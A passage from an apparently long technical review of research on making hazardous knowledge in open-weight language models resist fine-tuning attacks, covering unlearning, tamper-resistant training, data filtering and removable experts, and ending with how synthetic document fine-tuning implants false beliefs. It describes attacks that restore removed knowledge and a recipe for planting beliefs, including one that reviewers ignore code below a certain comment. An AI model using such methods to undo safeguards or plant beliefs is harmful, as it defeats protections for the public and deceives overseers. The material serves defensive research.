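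*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared unlearned image classifiers with one retrained from scratch without the deleted images. Relearning attacks worked against many unlearning methods, while the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted images stayed at 50%. The distance between an unlearned model's weights and the original weights predicted how well the model would resist. However, distance probably does not fully explain resistance in language models, because Deeb and Roger recovered the historical dates even after unlearning that had ruined the model's other knowledge.

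The direction of the change may also matter. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into components, which are directions at right angles to each other, and ranked them by how much the activations vary along each one. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

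Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along these, and much less of the change along the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that an attack reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a positive constant. Suppose ten steps reverse 90% of the change along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same ten steps would reverse only about 2% of the change, and the attacker would need 1,000 steps to reverse 90%.

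Xiao and colleagues argue that the real advantage is larger, because updates along minor components tend to cancel out across a batch of examples. The formula relies on a simplified model of training, so it is better at explaining why unlearning is fragile than at predicting how many steps an actual attack needs. Casper and colleagues leave open whether any method applied after pretraining can deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

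### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary unlearning judges a model by how it behaves at release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, instead judge it by how it behaves after someone has attacked it. Suppose two versions of a model both score 28% on hazardous biology, but a short fine-tuning run raises one to 60% and the other only to 32%. Ordinary unlearning has no reason to prefer either version, whereas their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), favours the second. It looks for weights θ that minimise:

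λ₁ · average of T(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned the model. The tamper-resistance loss T is low when the attacked model is still bad at predicting hazardous text, and the average is over different simulated attacks. R is a retain loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts.

This is a two-level optimisation because each evaluation of the defender's loss requires a training run by the attacker. In the inner loop, the program copies the current weights, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps and measures the tamper-resistance loss at several points along the run. In the outer loop, it uses these measurements to adjust the pre-attack weights, then discards the copy and starts again. The 750 outer steps required 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, run on eight high-end processors.

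Finding the best adjustment exactly would require calculating how a change to the starting weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which would take too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack's total effect on the weights as a fixed quantity δ, so that attack(θ) = θ + δ. It can then apply to the starting weights the same adjustment that would make the attacked weights safer.

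The choice of the loss T mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the defender for increasing the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. They had more success maximising entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. This eventually came to hold the attacker back throughout the simulated run.

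TAR first applies a form of unlearning similar to RMU, then trains the model against simulated attackers. The first stage alone lowered the biology score to 27.3%, but attacks brought it back up to 61.6% on average. With both stages, the average after attacks was 35.2%, so most of the resistance came from the second stage.

### What TAR's inventors reported

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows WMDP scores at release and their average after the attacks. The last column gives the MMLU score, without the subjects closest to the hazardous one:

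| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP with RMU, release → after attacks | WMDP with TAR, release → after attacks | MMLU, no defence → with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

These results are much better than RMU's, but the model loses between 7 and 13 points of general knowledge, far more than with RMU. An average over many attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied against some kinds of fine-tuning it had not simulated.

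An experiment in the TAR paper shows how much the method depends on which attacks are included in its training. One kind of attack broke an early version and raised the biology score to 58.7%. Adding short simulations of this attack to the training reduced the score to 29.7%, even against longer versions of the attack. The paper presents this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. But the developer of an open-weight model can patch only the weaknesses known before release, and attackers have unlimited time to find others.

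TAR withstood at least one kind of benign fine-tuning better than circuit breaking did. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on economics texts, its economics score rose by five points and its hazardous biology score by only two. However, if an ordinary user's data includes text from the hazardous field, the fine-tuned model may perform badly at everything.

### The re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues

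In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues tested the models that TAR's inventors had published. At the time, TAR's inventors claimed it could resist attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues used the inventors' code to rerun three attacks from the TAR paper, each 1,000 steps long. They repeated each attack five times, changing only random factors such as the order of the training examples.

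According to the original paper, two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45%. These results were within the range of Qi and colleagues' own runs. But for each attack, the best of their five runs exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's score, so an attacker who failed the first time could try again.

Small changes to the training settings made the attacks much more reliable. Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's apparent strength to instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which they suspect damaged the model. When the training was stable, the protection largely disappeared. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which contains biology texts whose content TAR was meant to preserve, also restored much of the model's score on hazardous knowledge. This suggests that TAR, like ordinary unlearning, had left much of the knowledge in the weights.

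Qi and colleagues recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge from the first published TAR model without fine-tuning it. The model scored about 25% on the standard WMDP test, which takes the most probable answer letter as the model's answer. It scored above 45% when they asked the same questions in its normal chat format and looked at its full replies.

They also found more damage than the MMLU scores had suggested. The second version of the TAR model solved 4.8% of the school-level maths problems in a common benchmark, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects (32.2% on one benchmark, up from 22.2%), perhaps because TAR's training had weakened the model's earlier refusal training.

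RepNoise, a defence that pushes the model's processing of harmful text towards random noise, did no better. The RepNoise paper reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. In Qi and colleagues' repeated runs, the most successful attacks made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. Deeb and Roger also applied their test to RepNoise and recovered as much knowledge as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

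### The reply

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this criticism in a later version of their paper. They had found that their retain set contained a lot of hazardous biology, which explained why the first model still produced this knowledge in chat format. They cleaned the data and trained new models, and Qi and colleagues no longer saw this weakness in them.

They also explained why their own tests had missed the effect of random order. A fault in a widely used software library had overridden their settings, so the attacks in their tests presented examples in orders that TAR had already trained against. After correcting the fault, they too found that results varied at 1,000 steps. They maintain that the protection is consistent for 500 steps in nearly all of their attacks, and they have changed the paper's claim of resistance from 5,000 steps to "hundreds of steps".

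The two teams therefore roughly agree that, against the attacks both have tried, TAR often holds for 500 steps and is unreliable at 1,000. RMU fails much sooner, but O'Brien and colleagues' attacks of 10,000 steps took less than a day, so a few hundred more steps would delay an attacker by perhaps an hour. TAR also leaves every user with a model that can hardly do school mathematics.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) re-examines TAR along with SEAM, a 2025 defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire on the attacker. The paper concludes that simple attacks work against defences of this kind.

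### Sharpness-aware and invariance training

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 try to make unlearning more stable without simulating whole attacks. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights where the unlearning survives any small change. In the notation of the ordinary unlearning objective, it minimises:

(largest value of F(θ + ε) for any ε no longer than ρ) + λ · R(θ)

F is the forget loss, which rises when the hazardous knowledge returns. The vector ε is a change to the weights, and ρ limits its length. Training therefore protects against the worst change within a short distance of the released weights.

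Suppose F rises by ½ · s · d² when an attacker moves the weights by a distance d, where s is the sharpness. If s is 100, moving them by 0.1 raises F by 0.5. If training reduces s to 1, the attacker has to move them ten times as far, by 1, to get the same rise. Moving them farther takes more fine-tuning, but a fine-tuning run has no fixed limit like ρ, so the attacker can keep going.

Invariance training adds a penalty meant to keep the unlearning intact when someone later fine-tunes the model for other tasks. This suits users who are not trying to undo the unlearning, but it gives less assurance against an attacker who searches for the data and settings that best undo it.

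Xiao and colleagues report that sharpness-aware training still changes mainly the dominant components, and that relearning easily reverses those changes. They had an interest in this finding because they developed a competing method, but their explanation fits the general pattern that training can make unlearning more stable without making it deeper.

### Unlearning along minor components

Xiao and colleagues' own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), directs changes to the minor components of the model's activations, where relearning reverses them more slowly. Before unlearning, MCU finds the dominant components of the activations on the forget set. It then subtracts these when calculating the forget loss, so only changes along the minor components affect that loss.

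They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a relative of circuit breaking that acts on one type of component within each layer. They also combined it with an earlier technique, CIR, which removes dominant components from the weight updates instead of from the loss. They used Deeb and Roger's test, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the questions and testing it on the rest. These are the results for cybersecurity:

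| Method | MMLU | WMDP at release | WMDP after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

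The best combination keeps nearly all of the model's general knowledge, and fine-tuning raises its cybersecurity score by only about six points. But MCU contributes little on its own. It lowers the score after fine-tuning by less than one point when added to RMU and by about four when added to MLP Breaking. With MLP Breaking, most of the improvement comes from CIR, which lowers that score from 55.8% to 37.2%, and adding MCU then lowers it by almost six points more.

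The gains are smaller in biology with RMU. The score after fine-tuning was 49.8% for RMU alone, 48.7% with MCU and 47.6% with CIR. All these figures come from MCU's inventors. Deeb and Roger's test detects hidden knowledge with a small set of questions, but it doesn't measure how long a defence resists a determined attacker. TAR's early results also looked strong until other people repeated the attacks.

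### Gradient sealing

Even perfect removal would not stop an attacker from teaching the model the hazardous material again. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to make a model slow to learn a forbidden subject, whether or not it knew the subject before.

Ordinary unlearning does not stop a model from learning facts about the same subject during later fine-tuning. Researchers took a model with two billion weights that had never seen the biographies of 20 invented authors, and applied unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, using a few facts about each author. They then fine-tuned it on eight other facts per author, 160 in total, and measured how readily it reproduced them. On a scale where higher means easier to extract, the score rose from 0.112 to 0.326 after NPO and from 0.032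 to 0.257 after RMU. Because the model had never seen the biographies, these increases could not have come from recovering hidden knowledge.

Gradient sealing relies on how the units inside a model respond to their inputs. A simple unit passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one. If the input is −3, raising it to −2.9 still gives zero. Fine-tuning adjusts weights according to how small changes to them would affect the result, so there is no basis for adjusting the weights that feed a unit whose input is negative. Many language models use smoother units, which respond very weakly to strongly negative inputs.

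The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model briefly on sample texts from the forbidden subject and notes which units' inputs rise most. The developer then returns to the original weights and trains the model so that these units' inputs are far below zero on such texts. This training also suppresses forbidden answers and preserves ordinary behaviour. The method takes less computation than penalising the size of the attacker's updates directly, which would require a more complex calculation at every step.

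In a preliminary experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues checked whether they had found the right units. They fine-tuned a model on the forbidden facts while blocking updates through the 10% of units in each layer that had seemed most important. The model learned about 24% less, so these units matter, but roughly three quarters of the learning took place without them. Blocking updates also requires control over the fine-tuning, which no developer has after publishing the weights.

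They report that the finished method resists fine-tuning better than ordinary unlearning on WMDP and TOFU, across several model families. These are again the inventors' own tests. They count an attack as successful only if the model also remains useful for ordinary tasks, arguing that a model that has lost its general abilities has probably just memorised the attacker's data. This requirement is reasonable if the attacker wants a capable assistant, but an attacker with a narrow purpose might accept a model that is bad at everything else.

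### Reapplying an update after fine-tuning

McKinney and colleagues repair K-FADE after fine-tuning by adding its weight change again. This works if the customer fine-tunes the model through an API and never receives the weights, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights would skip the repair. A conscientious company could apply it to its own copy of an open model, which would help if fine-tuning had accidentally removed the safeguard, but only if the developer had published the weight change or the company could compute it.

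### TamperBench and the problem of comparison

These defences are difficult to rank because their inventors used different models, attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by offering a systematic way to stress-test the safety of language models under fine-tuning and other kinds of tampering. Shared tests matter most for new designs such as MCU and gradient sealing, since inventors who choose their own attacks may overlook the ones that work.

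Casper and colleagues describe an earlier toolkit by the same team as one of two recent attempts to evaluate models under a range of attacks. They write that neither fully solves the problem, because results still depend on the training settings, the variety of attacks, and whether testers count steps, tokens, computing power or effort. Casper also co-wrote TamperBench, so this is not a rival's criticism. He and his colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

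## Keeping hazardous knowledge out during pretraining

Developers apply unlearning to a model that already has hazardous knowledge, and most methods leave much of that knowledge in the weights. Pretraining data filtering instead removes the relevant texts before training begins. Fine-tuning should then have nothing to recover, so an attacker would have to teach the model the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, the main test of this idea, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with and without such texts and then attacked both.

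### A filter in two stages

A pretraining dataset contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many to examine closely, so O'Brien and colleagues began with a keyword list. They used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract scientific terms from papers in the WMDP biology forget set, and kept only terms unlikely to appear in general text. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, passed this stage and stayed in the dataset.

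A classifier then examines the rest and estimates how likely each text is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team built it by training ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier can return a newspaper article about a hospital outbreak to the dataset, for example, if the article contains two of the keywords but teaches nothing dangerous. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the classifier might have missed the same knowledge in other forms. To reduce this risk, the team also trained it on papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles.

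Building and running the filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The filtering run used about 19% as many chip-hours as pretraining: 80 processors for about a day and a half (2,880 chip-hours), compared with 128 processors for five days (15,360 chip-hours). The keyword search runs on ordinary computer chips, so the specialised processors were probably idle for part of the filtering run. Filtering's share should shrink for larger models, because only the training work grows with model size.

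The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens came from a separate final stage with more instructional and specialised text. The strictest filter uses only keywords and removes every document they flag, which is 8.42% of the main dataset and 9.36% of the final-stage data. Adding the classifier in the final stage reduces the share removed to 4.96%, so the classifier labelled almost half of the flagged documents as harmless.

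### Effects on biology and general ability

O'Brien and colleagues tried all four combinations of the two filters. The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions without answer choices, where guessing yields about 25%, and on general tests. The average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | WMDP biology | MMLU | General average |
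|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

Every filter reduces the biology score to about chance. The paper reports no loss of unrelated abilities, and three of the four filtered models have higher average scores than the unfiltered one. But the higher averages come largely from one test, in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage. MMLU scores fall for all four filtered models, by between 0.1 and 1.8 points, though some of that fall may be intended because MMLU includes virology. Even the largest drop is much smaller than the 7 to 13 points that Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost with TAR.

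A model this size, trained on so little text, is weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the ordinary multiple-choice version of the biology test, and spent the rest of its computing budget on filtering experiments. There was therefore only a modest amount of biology knowledge for filtering to keep out.

### The 10,000-step attack in perspective

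O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning each one for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers from the forget set, in four separate runs. The filtered models resisted this training throughout. Circuit breaking did better than filtering in only one case among the attacks that tamper with the model itself, when the attack directly altered the model's internal activations and the test included answer choices. It also did better against prompts that contained solved examples.

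The paper reports a more than tenfold advantage over defences added after pretraining. The team compared its method only with circuit breaking, with and without extra training against simulated attacks on the activations. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute to run and outside testers had already found serious problems with it. TAR's inventors now claim resistance for hundreds of steps, so the tenfold figure is still plausible, although the two teams used different attacks and models.

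The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost only $340 even at $10 per chip-hour. The developer used about 85 times as many chip-hours for filtering and about 450 times as many for pretraining, but the attacker doesn't have to do either.

The case for filtering therefore depends partly on how hard it is to get the training text. It was easy in the experiment, because the forget set consists of published papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and researchers can register to download the set. WMDP cost $200,000 to make, but that also paid for the test questions and material on other subjects, so the biology papers alone must have cost less to assemble. An attacker who wanted dangerous material rather than a harmless stand-in would probably have to find and check it without such a collection.

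The attackers in the experiment already had the papers on which the questions were based, and the filtered models still resisted. The result therefore measures how slowly a model learns from good text. A real attacker would also have to find that text, and this search would be the only obstacle left if a better attack sped up the learning.

Filtering also creates a new hazard for the developer, because it gathers the texts an attacker would want into one collection. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to publish theirs.

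### When the attacker supplies the text

A filtered model can still use hazardous information provided in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of papers in the forget set. The model saw only the question in the closed-book version, while the open-book version added the abstract, which made the answer obvious even to a non-expert. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book questions.

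Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them do much worse on the open-book questions, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of supplied text too. It also made them more resistant to attacks that put 16 solved examples in the prompt and to attacks on their activations. It added little or no resistance to fine-tuning.

None of the combinations withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt, probably because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and the supplied text then provides the facts that filtering kept out. An attacker with the weights can do both. Filtering is more useful against someone who lacks the right document, or who needs the model to combine knowledge from more sources than fit in a prompt.

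For a closed model, the ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use research, but only for trusted users, such as a verified virologist who needs expert help. Identity checks would then control access to the database, and the provider could withdraw that access without retraining the model.

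Filtering seems to work better for some kinds of behaviour than others. Models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to turn toxic, and some are easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge, whereas a laboratory fact appears in only a small share of documents. Casper and colleagues write that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but has failed for narrower topics. Tse and colleagues call data curation one of the strongest layers of defence for open-weight models, but advise against relying on it alone because researchers don't yet know which texts produce which capabilities.

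### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, with a much less encouraging result. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the company reused its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also used only about half as much text from several biology datasets.

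Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the company's closed model o4-mini. The two perform similarly on general tests, but o4-mini did not have its biology data cut in this way, so it should have done better on biology if filtering worked. The team first trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the scores. gpt-oss then did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. The team concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains.

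They also saw a possible benefit in this, since an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology if halving the biology data made so little difference. But they acknowledged elsewhere in the paper that restoring the documents the filter removed might still increase the model's hazardous capabilities, and they did not test this.

Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that the success of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it. They find it hard to say more because model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed. Even on the available facts, this filtering differed greatly from that in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document they could find. If a developer only halves a dataset, a model trained on trillions of tokens with a focus on science can probably learn the same facts from what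 remains.

The comparison is also less direct than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI did not train an unfiltered gpt-oss, and o4-mini may differ from gpt-oss in many ways besides biology data. The result is good evidence that modest cuts to biology data do not reliably produce a model that lacks hazardous knowledge, but it provides little evidence about strict filtering.

### Filtering single words and proteins

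When a document contains a dangerous paragraph, a document-level filter either keeps that paragraph or removes the harmless pages around it too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead. They were partly inspired by GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from the few French phrases in its English training texts. Short passages can evidently teach a model something unrelated to the rest of the document.

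The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They tested two ways of removing medical tokens. In the first, the model can read a medical token as context but does not learn to predict it. The second also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced knowledge of ordinary biology less than removing whole documents did.

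Rathi and Radford measure the effect by estimating how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally badly. For the largest model, this was less than 1/7,000 of the computation actually used with token removal, compared with about 1/30 with document filtering. The gap grew with the size of the model. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but the figure describes the model at release, not the effort needed to undo the filtering. They report that the filtering was about ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

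Rathi and Radford found that models with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This counts against the worry that a model ignorant of a subject cannot recognise dangerous questions about it. They also found that an imprecise classifier can work if the developer sets it to remove more text and accepts the extra training.

Filtering has also been effective in models that process proteins instead of language, the kind of tool that the *Know Your Scientist* scheme would put behind identity checks. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 35 million to 3 billion weights, trained without viral proteins. Filtering made them worse at modelling viral proteins but not others, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Developers usually publish the weights of such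 tools, so a safeguard that works without controlling access would be especially useful.

### Adding suppression to pretraining

A model trained on filtered data can still learn parts of the removed subject from the remaining texts. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add a second measure that pushes the model away from the subject during pretraining. They too used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They first removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical part of the removed text, to make the model less likely to produce it.

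Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but here ordinary training continues between the suppression steps and can repair damage to other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows how many million tokens this took:

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
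|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER required over 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. Its advantage grew with model size, whereas RMU, applied after pretraining, never added much. The side effects were small on general text and somewhat larger in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

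Fine-tuning still undid every method. The 2.09 million tokens needed against DETER are 0.01% of the number used in pretraining, and an attacker could process them very quickly. When Glarou and Jaggi ran longer attacks on their two largest models, the DETER models ended up answering medical questions about as well as the models with token filtering. Much of DETER's advantage may therefore be that it slows the early part of an attack.

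These budgets are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi count tokens until the model predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The model can probably get part of the way there by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues ask factual questions, which a model cannot answer from style alone. DETER's result is therefore evidence that suppression improves on filtering, not that filtering fails after 100,000 tokens.

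### Distillation into a fresh model

Developers can also get a model without hidden knowledge through distillation, in which they train a second model, starting from fresh weights, to imitate the predictions of a model that has been through unlearning. Knowledge that never appears in those predictions should not reach the second model.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues tested applying unlearning to a model and then distilling it into a new one. According to Rathi and Radford, the new model can match one trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments stopped at models with 500 million weights and attacks of 500 steps, so they are much weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance*. Distillation also requires the developer to train two models, but it might keep out knowledge that a document filter misses, if unlearning has suppressed that knowledge in the first model.

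### Removable experts and two versions of a model

A developer may want to provide hazardous knowledge to some users, such as vaccine researchers, and withhold it from everyone else. Filtering would require training two models. One model would be enough if the developer could remove the part containing that knowledge. Earlier methods create such a part during pretraining by letting hazardous texts change only certain weights. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to create one in a model that has already been trained.

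Their method, REX, uses mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many blocks of weights called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. REX works in three steps:

1. The developer finds the experts that hazardous texts use more than ordinary texts do, and adds copies of them to the model. The originals stay, but the developer scales them down to weaken what they contribute.
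2. Training continues on both kinds of text. Hazardous texts can change only the new experts and the router. Ordinary texts have to manage without the new experts, so the old ones keep their general abilities while the hazardous knowledge in them fades.
3. The developer removes the new experts and uses a light form of RMU to suppress what is left.

In the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than three points. Jin and colleagues then ran 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the biology score of the REX model from 32.4% to 42.8% and that of a model with RMU alone from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%.

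This comparison does not show how well the public model would withstand an attack. In REX, the developer puts the removable experts back during ordinary fine-tuning, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge, and takes them out again before release. An attacker would download the reduced model and train it without them, probably on hazardous texts. The final RMU step is also a weakness, because fine-tuning easily reverses it.

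REX's clearest use is releasing two versions of a model. Verified users could use the full model, ideally on the developer's own servers, while the public downloads the reduced one. Identity checks would then protect only the hazardous part, and people who need a private copy for ordinary work could get one without a check. As with any tiered release, only a few people could receive the full weights, because a leak would undo the protection.

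### Why ignorance does not guarantee slow relearning

All these methods aim for a model that contains as little hazardous information as possible. Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal states this goal as zero mutual information between the weights and the hazardous answers. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that meeting this goal does not guarantee that a model will take a long time to learn those answers.

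Their example is a model with a single weight, *a*. The input X is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the same number as the input. The model answers *a* · X. At release *a* is 0, so the model answers 0 every time and reveals nothing about the correct answer. Fine-tuning tries to reduce this error:

½ · (aX − X)² = ½ · (a − 1)²

X drops out because X² is always 1. At *a* = 0, the model has no knowledge of the answers. The slope of the error there is −1, so one fine-tuning step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, where the model answers every question correctly.

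It learns so fast because the input already contains everything it needs, and only one weight has to change. A filtered language model may be in a similar position, though to a lesser degree. It has never read the hazardous papers, but ordinary biology texts may have taught it most of the concepts it needs to understand them.

A slightly larger example shows that an ignorant model may also never relearn. Suppose the model answers *a* · *b* · X, where *a* and *b* are its weights. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it answers 0 every time, and one fine-tuning step makes it perfect. If both weights are 0, it also answers 0 every time, but changing either weight alone has no effect on the answer. The slope is therefore zero for both weights, and ordinary fine-tuning never moves them. The two models are equally ignorant, so a test at release could not tell them apart.

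DETER provides a less artificial example. Training programs store running averages of past updates, and Glarou and Jaggi tried sharing these between ordinary training and suppression instead of keeping them separate. In a model with 224 million weights, sharing the averages made the error on medical text at release much higher but made the suppression easier to undo. Undoing it took 2.5 times as much fine-tuning as for a model with filtering alone, compared with 3.4 times when the averages were separate.

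Rosati and colleagues also retested two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned each on part of the WMDP biology test for only 293 steps, in three runs. They then repeated this after a quick change to the filtered model's weights that leaves all its answers the same but alters how it responds to training. These were the average scores at the end:

| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
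|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The change let the filtered model catch up on the questions it had trained on and cut its deficit on the others from about 15 points to six. With only three runs, the remaining gap could partly be chance. A similar change in the opposite direction slowed the unfiltered model, which then needed 225 steps instead of 125 to reach 60% on the training questions, more than the 150 that the unchanged filtered model needed.

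Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can make such changes, but they later limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget. The narrower conclusion is easier to defend, because the filtered model still scored lower on the held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge. Training on test questions for 293 steps also differs from training on research papers for 10,000, since a model can improve at answering multiple-choice questions without learning much biology. But the change takes almost no effort, and O'Brien and colleagues did not include it in their attacks, so it is unknown whether their filtered models would still resist 10,000 steps of training by an attacker who used it.

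## How false facts are implanted in a model

Unlearning and filtering are meant to leave a model unable to answer hazardous questions, whereas an implanted false fact gives it a wrong answer. Researchers have mostly used harmless claims about cooking, physics and the news to study implanted facts.

The main technique is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on invented documents. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) described the procedure and tested it on several models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Later that year, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two simpler ways of changing what a model believes. The second study was a harder test of the method, but it was not independent of the first because some researchers worked on both.

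### From a false claim to a training set

One of the published examples is bad baking advice. Cakes normally bake at 350°F (177°C), and recipes call for butter at room temperature. The false version recommends 450°F (232°C) and frozen butter. A developer would implant it as follows:

1. The developer prepares a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences.
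2. A language model takes the key facts from this description and suggests kinds of documents that might mention them, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then plans specific documents of each kind.
3. The language model writes the documents, criticises each one and revises it.
4. The developer fine-tunes the target model on the documents as if they were more pretraining text.

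Slocum and colleagues usually implanted each claim with 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. That is about a fifteenth of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. Generating the documents cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with a cheaper model from OpenAI. At eight documents per step, one pass through them takes 5,000 steps.

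Belief typically began to appear after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more. For plausible claims, the developer can also train repeatedly on a smaller set of documents. This worked less well for a claim that human reviewers always ignore computer code below a certain comment. Training on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, for the same number of steps, reduced belief in that claim from 80% to 50%.

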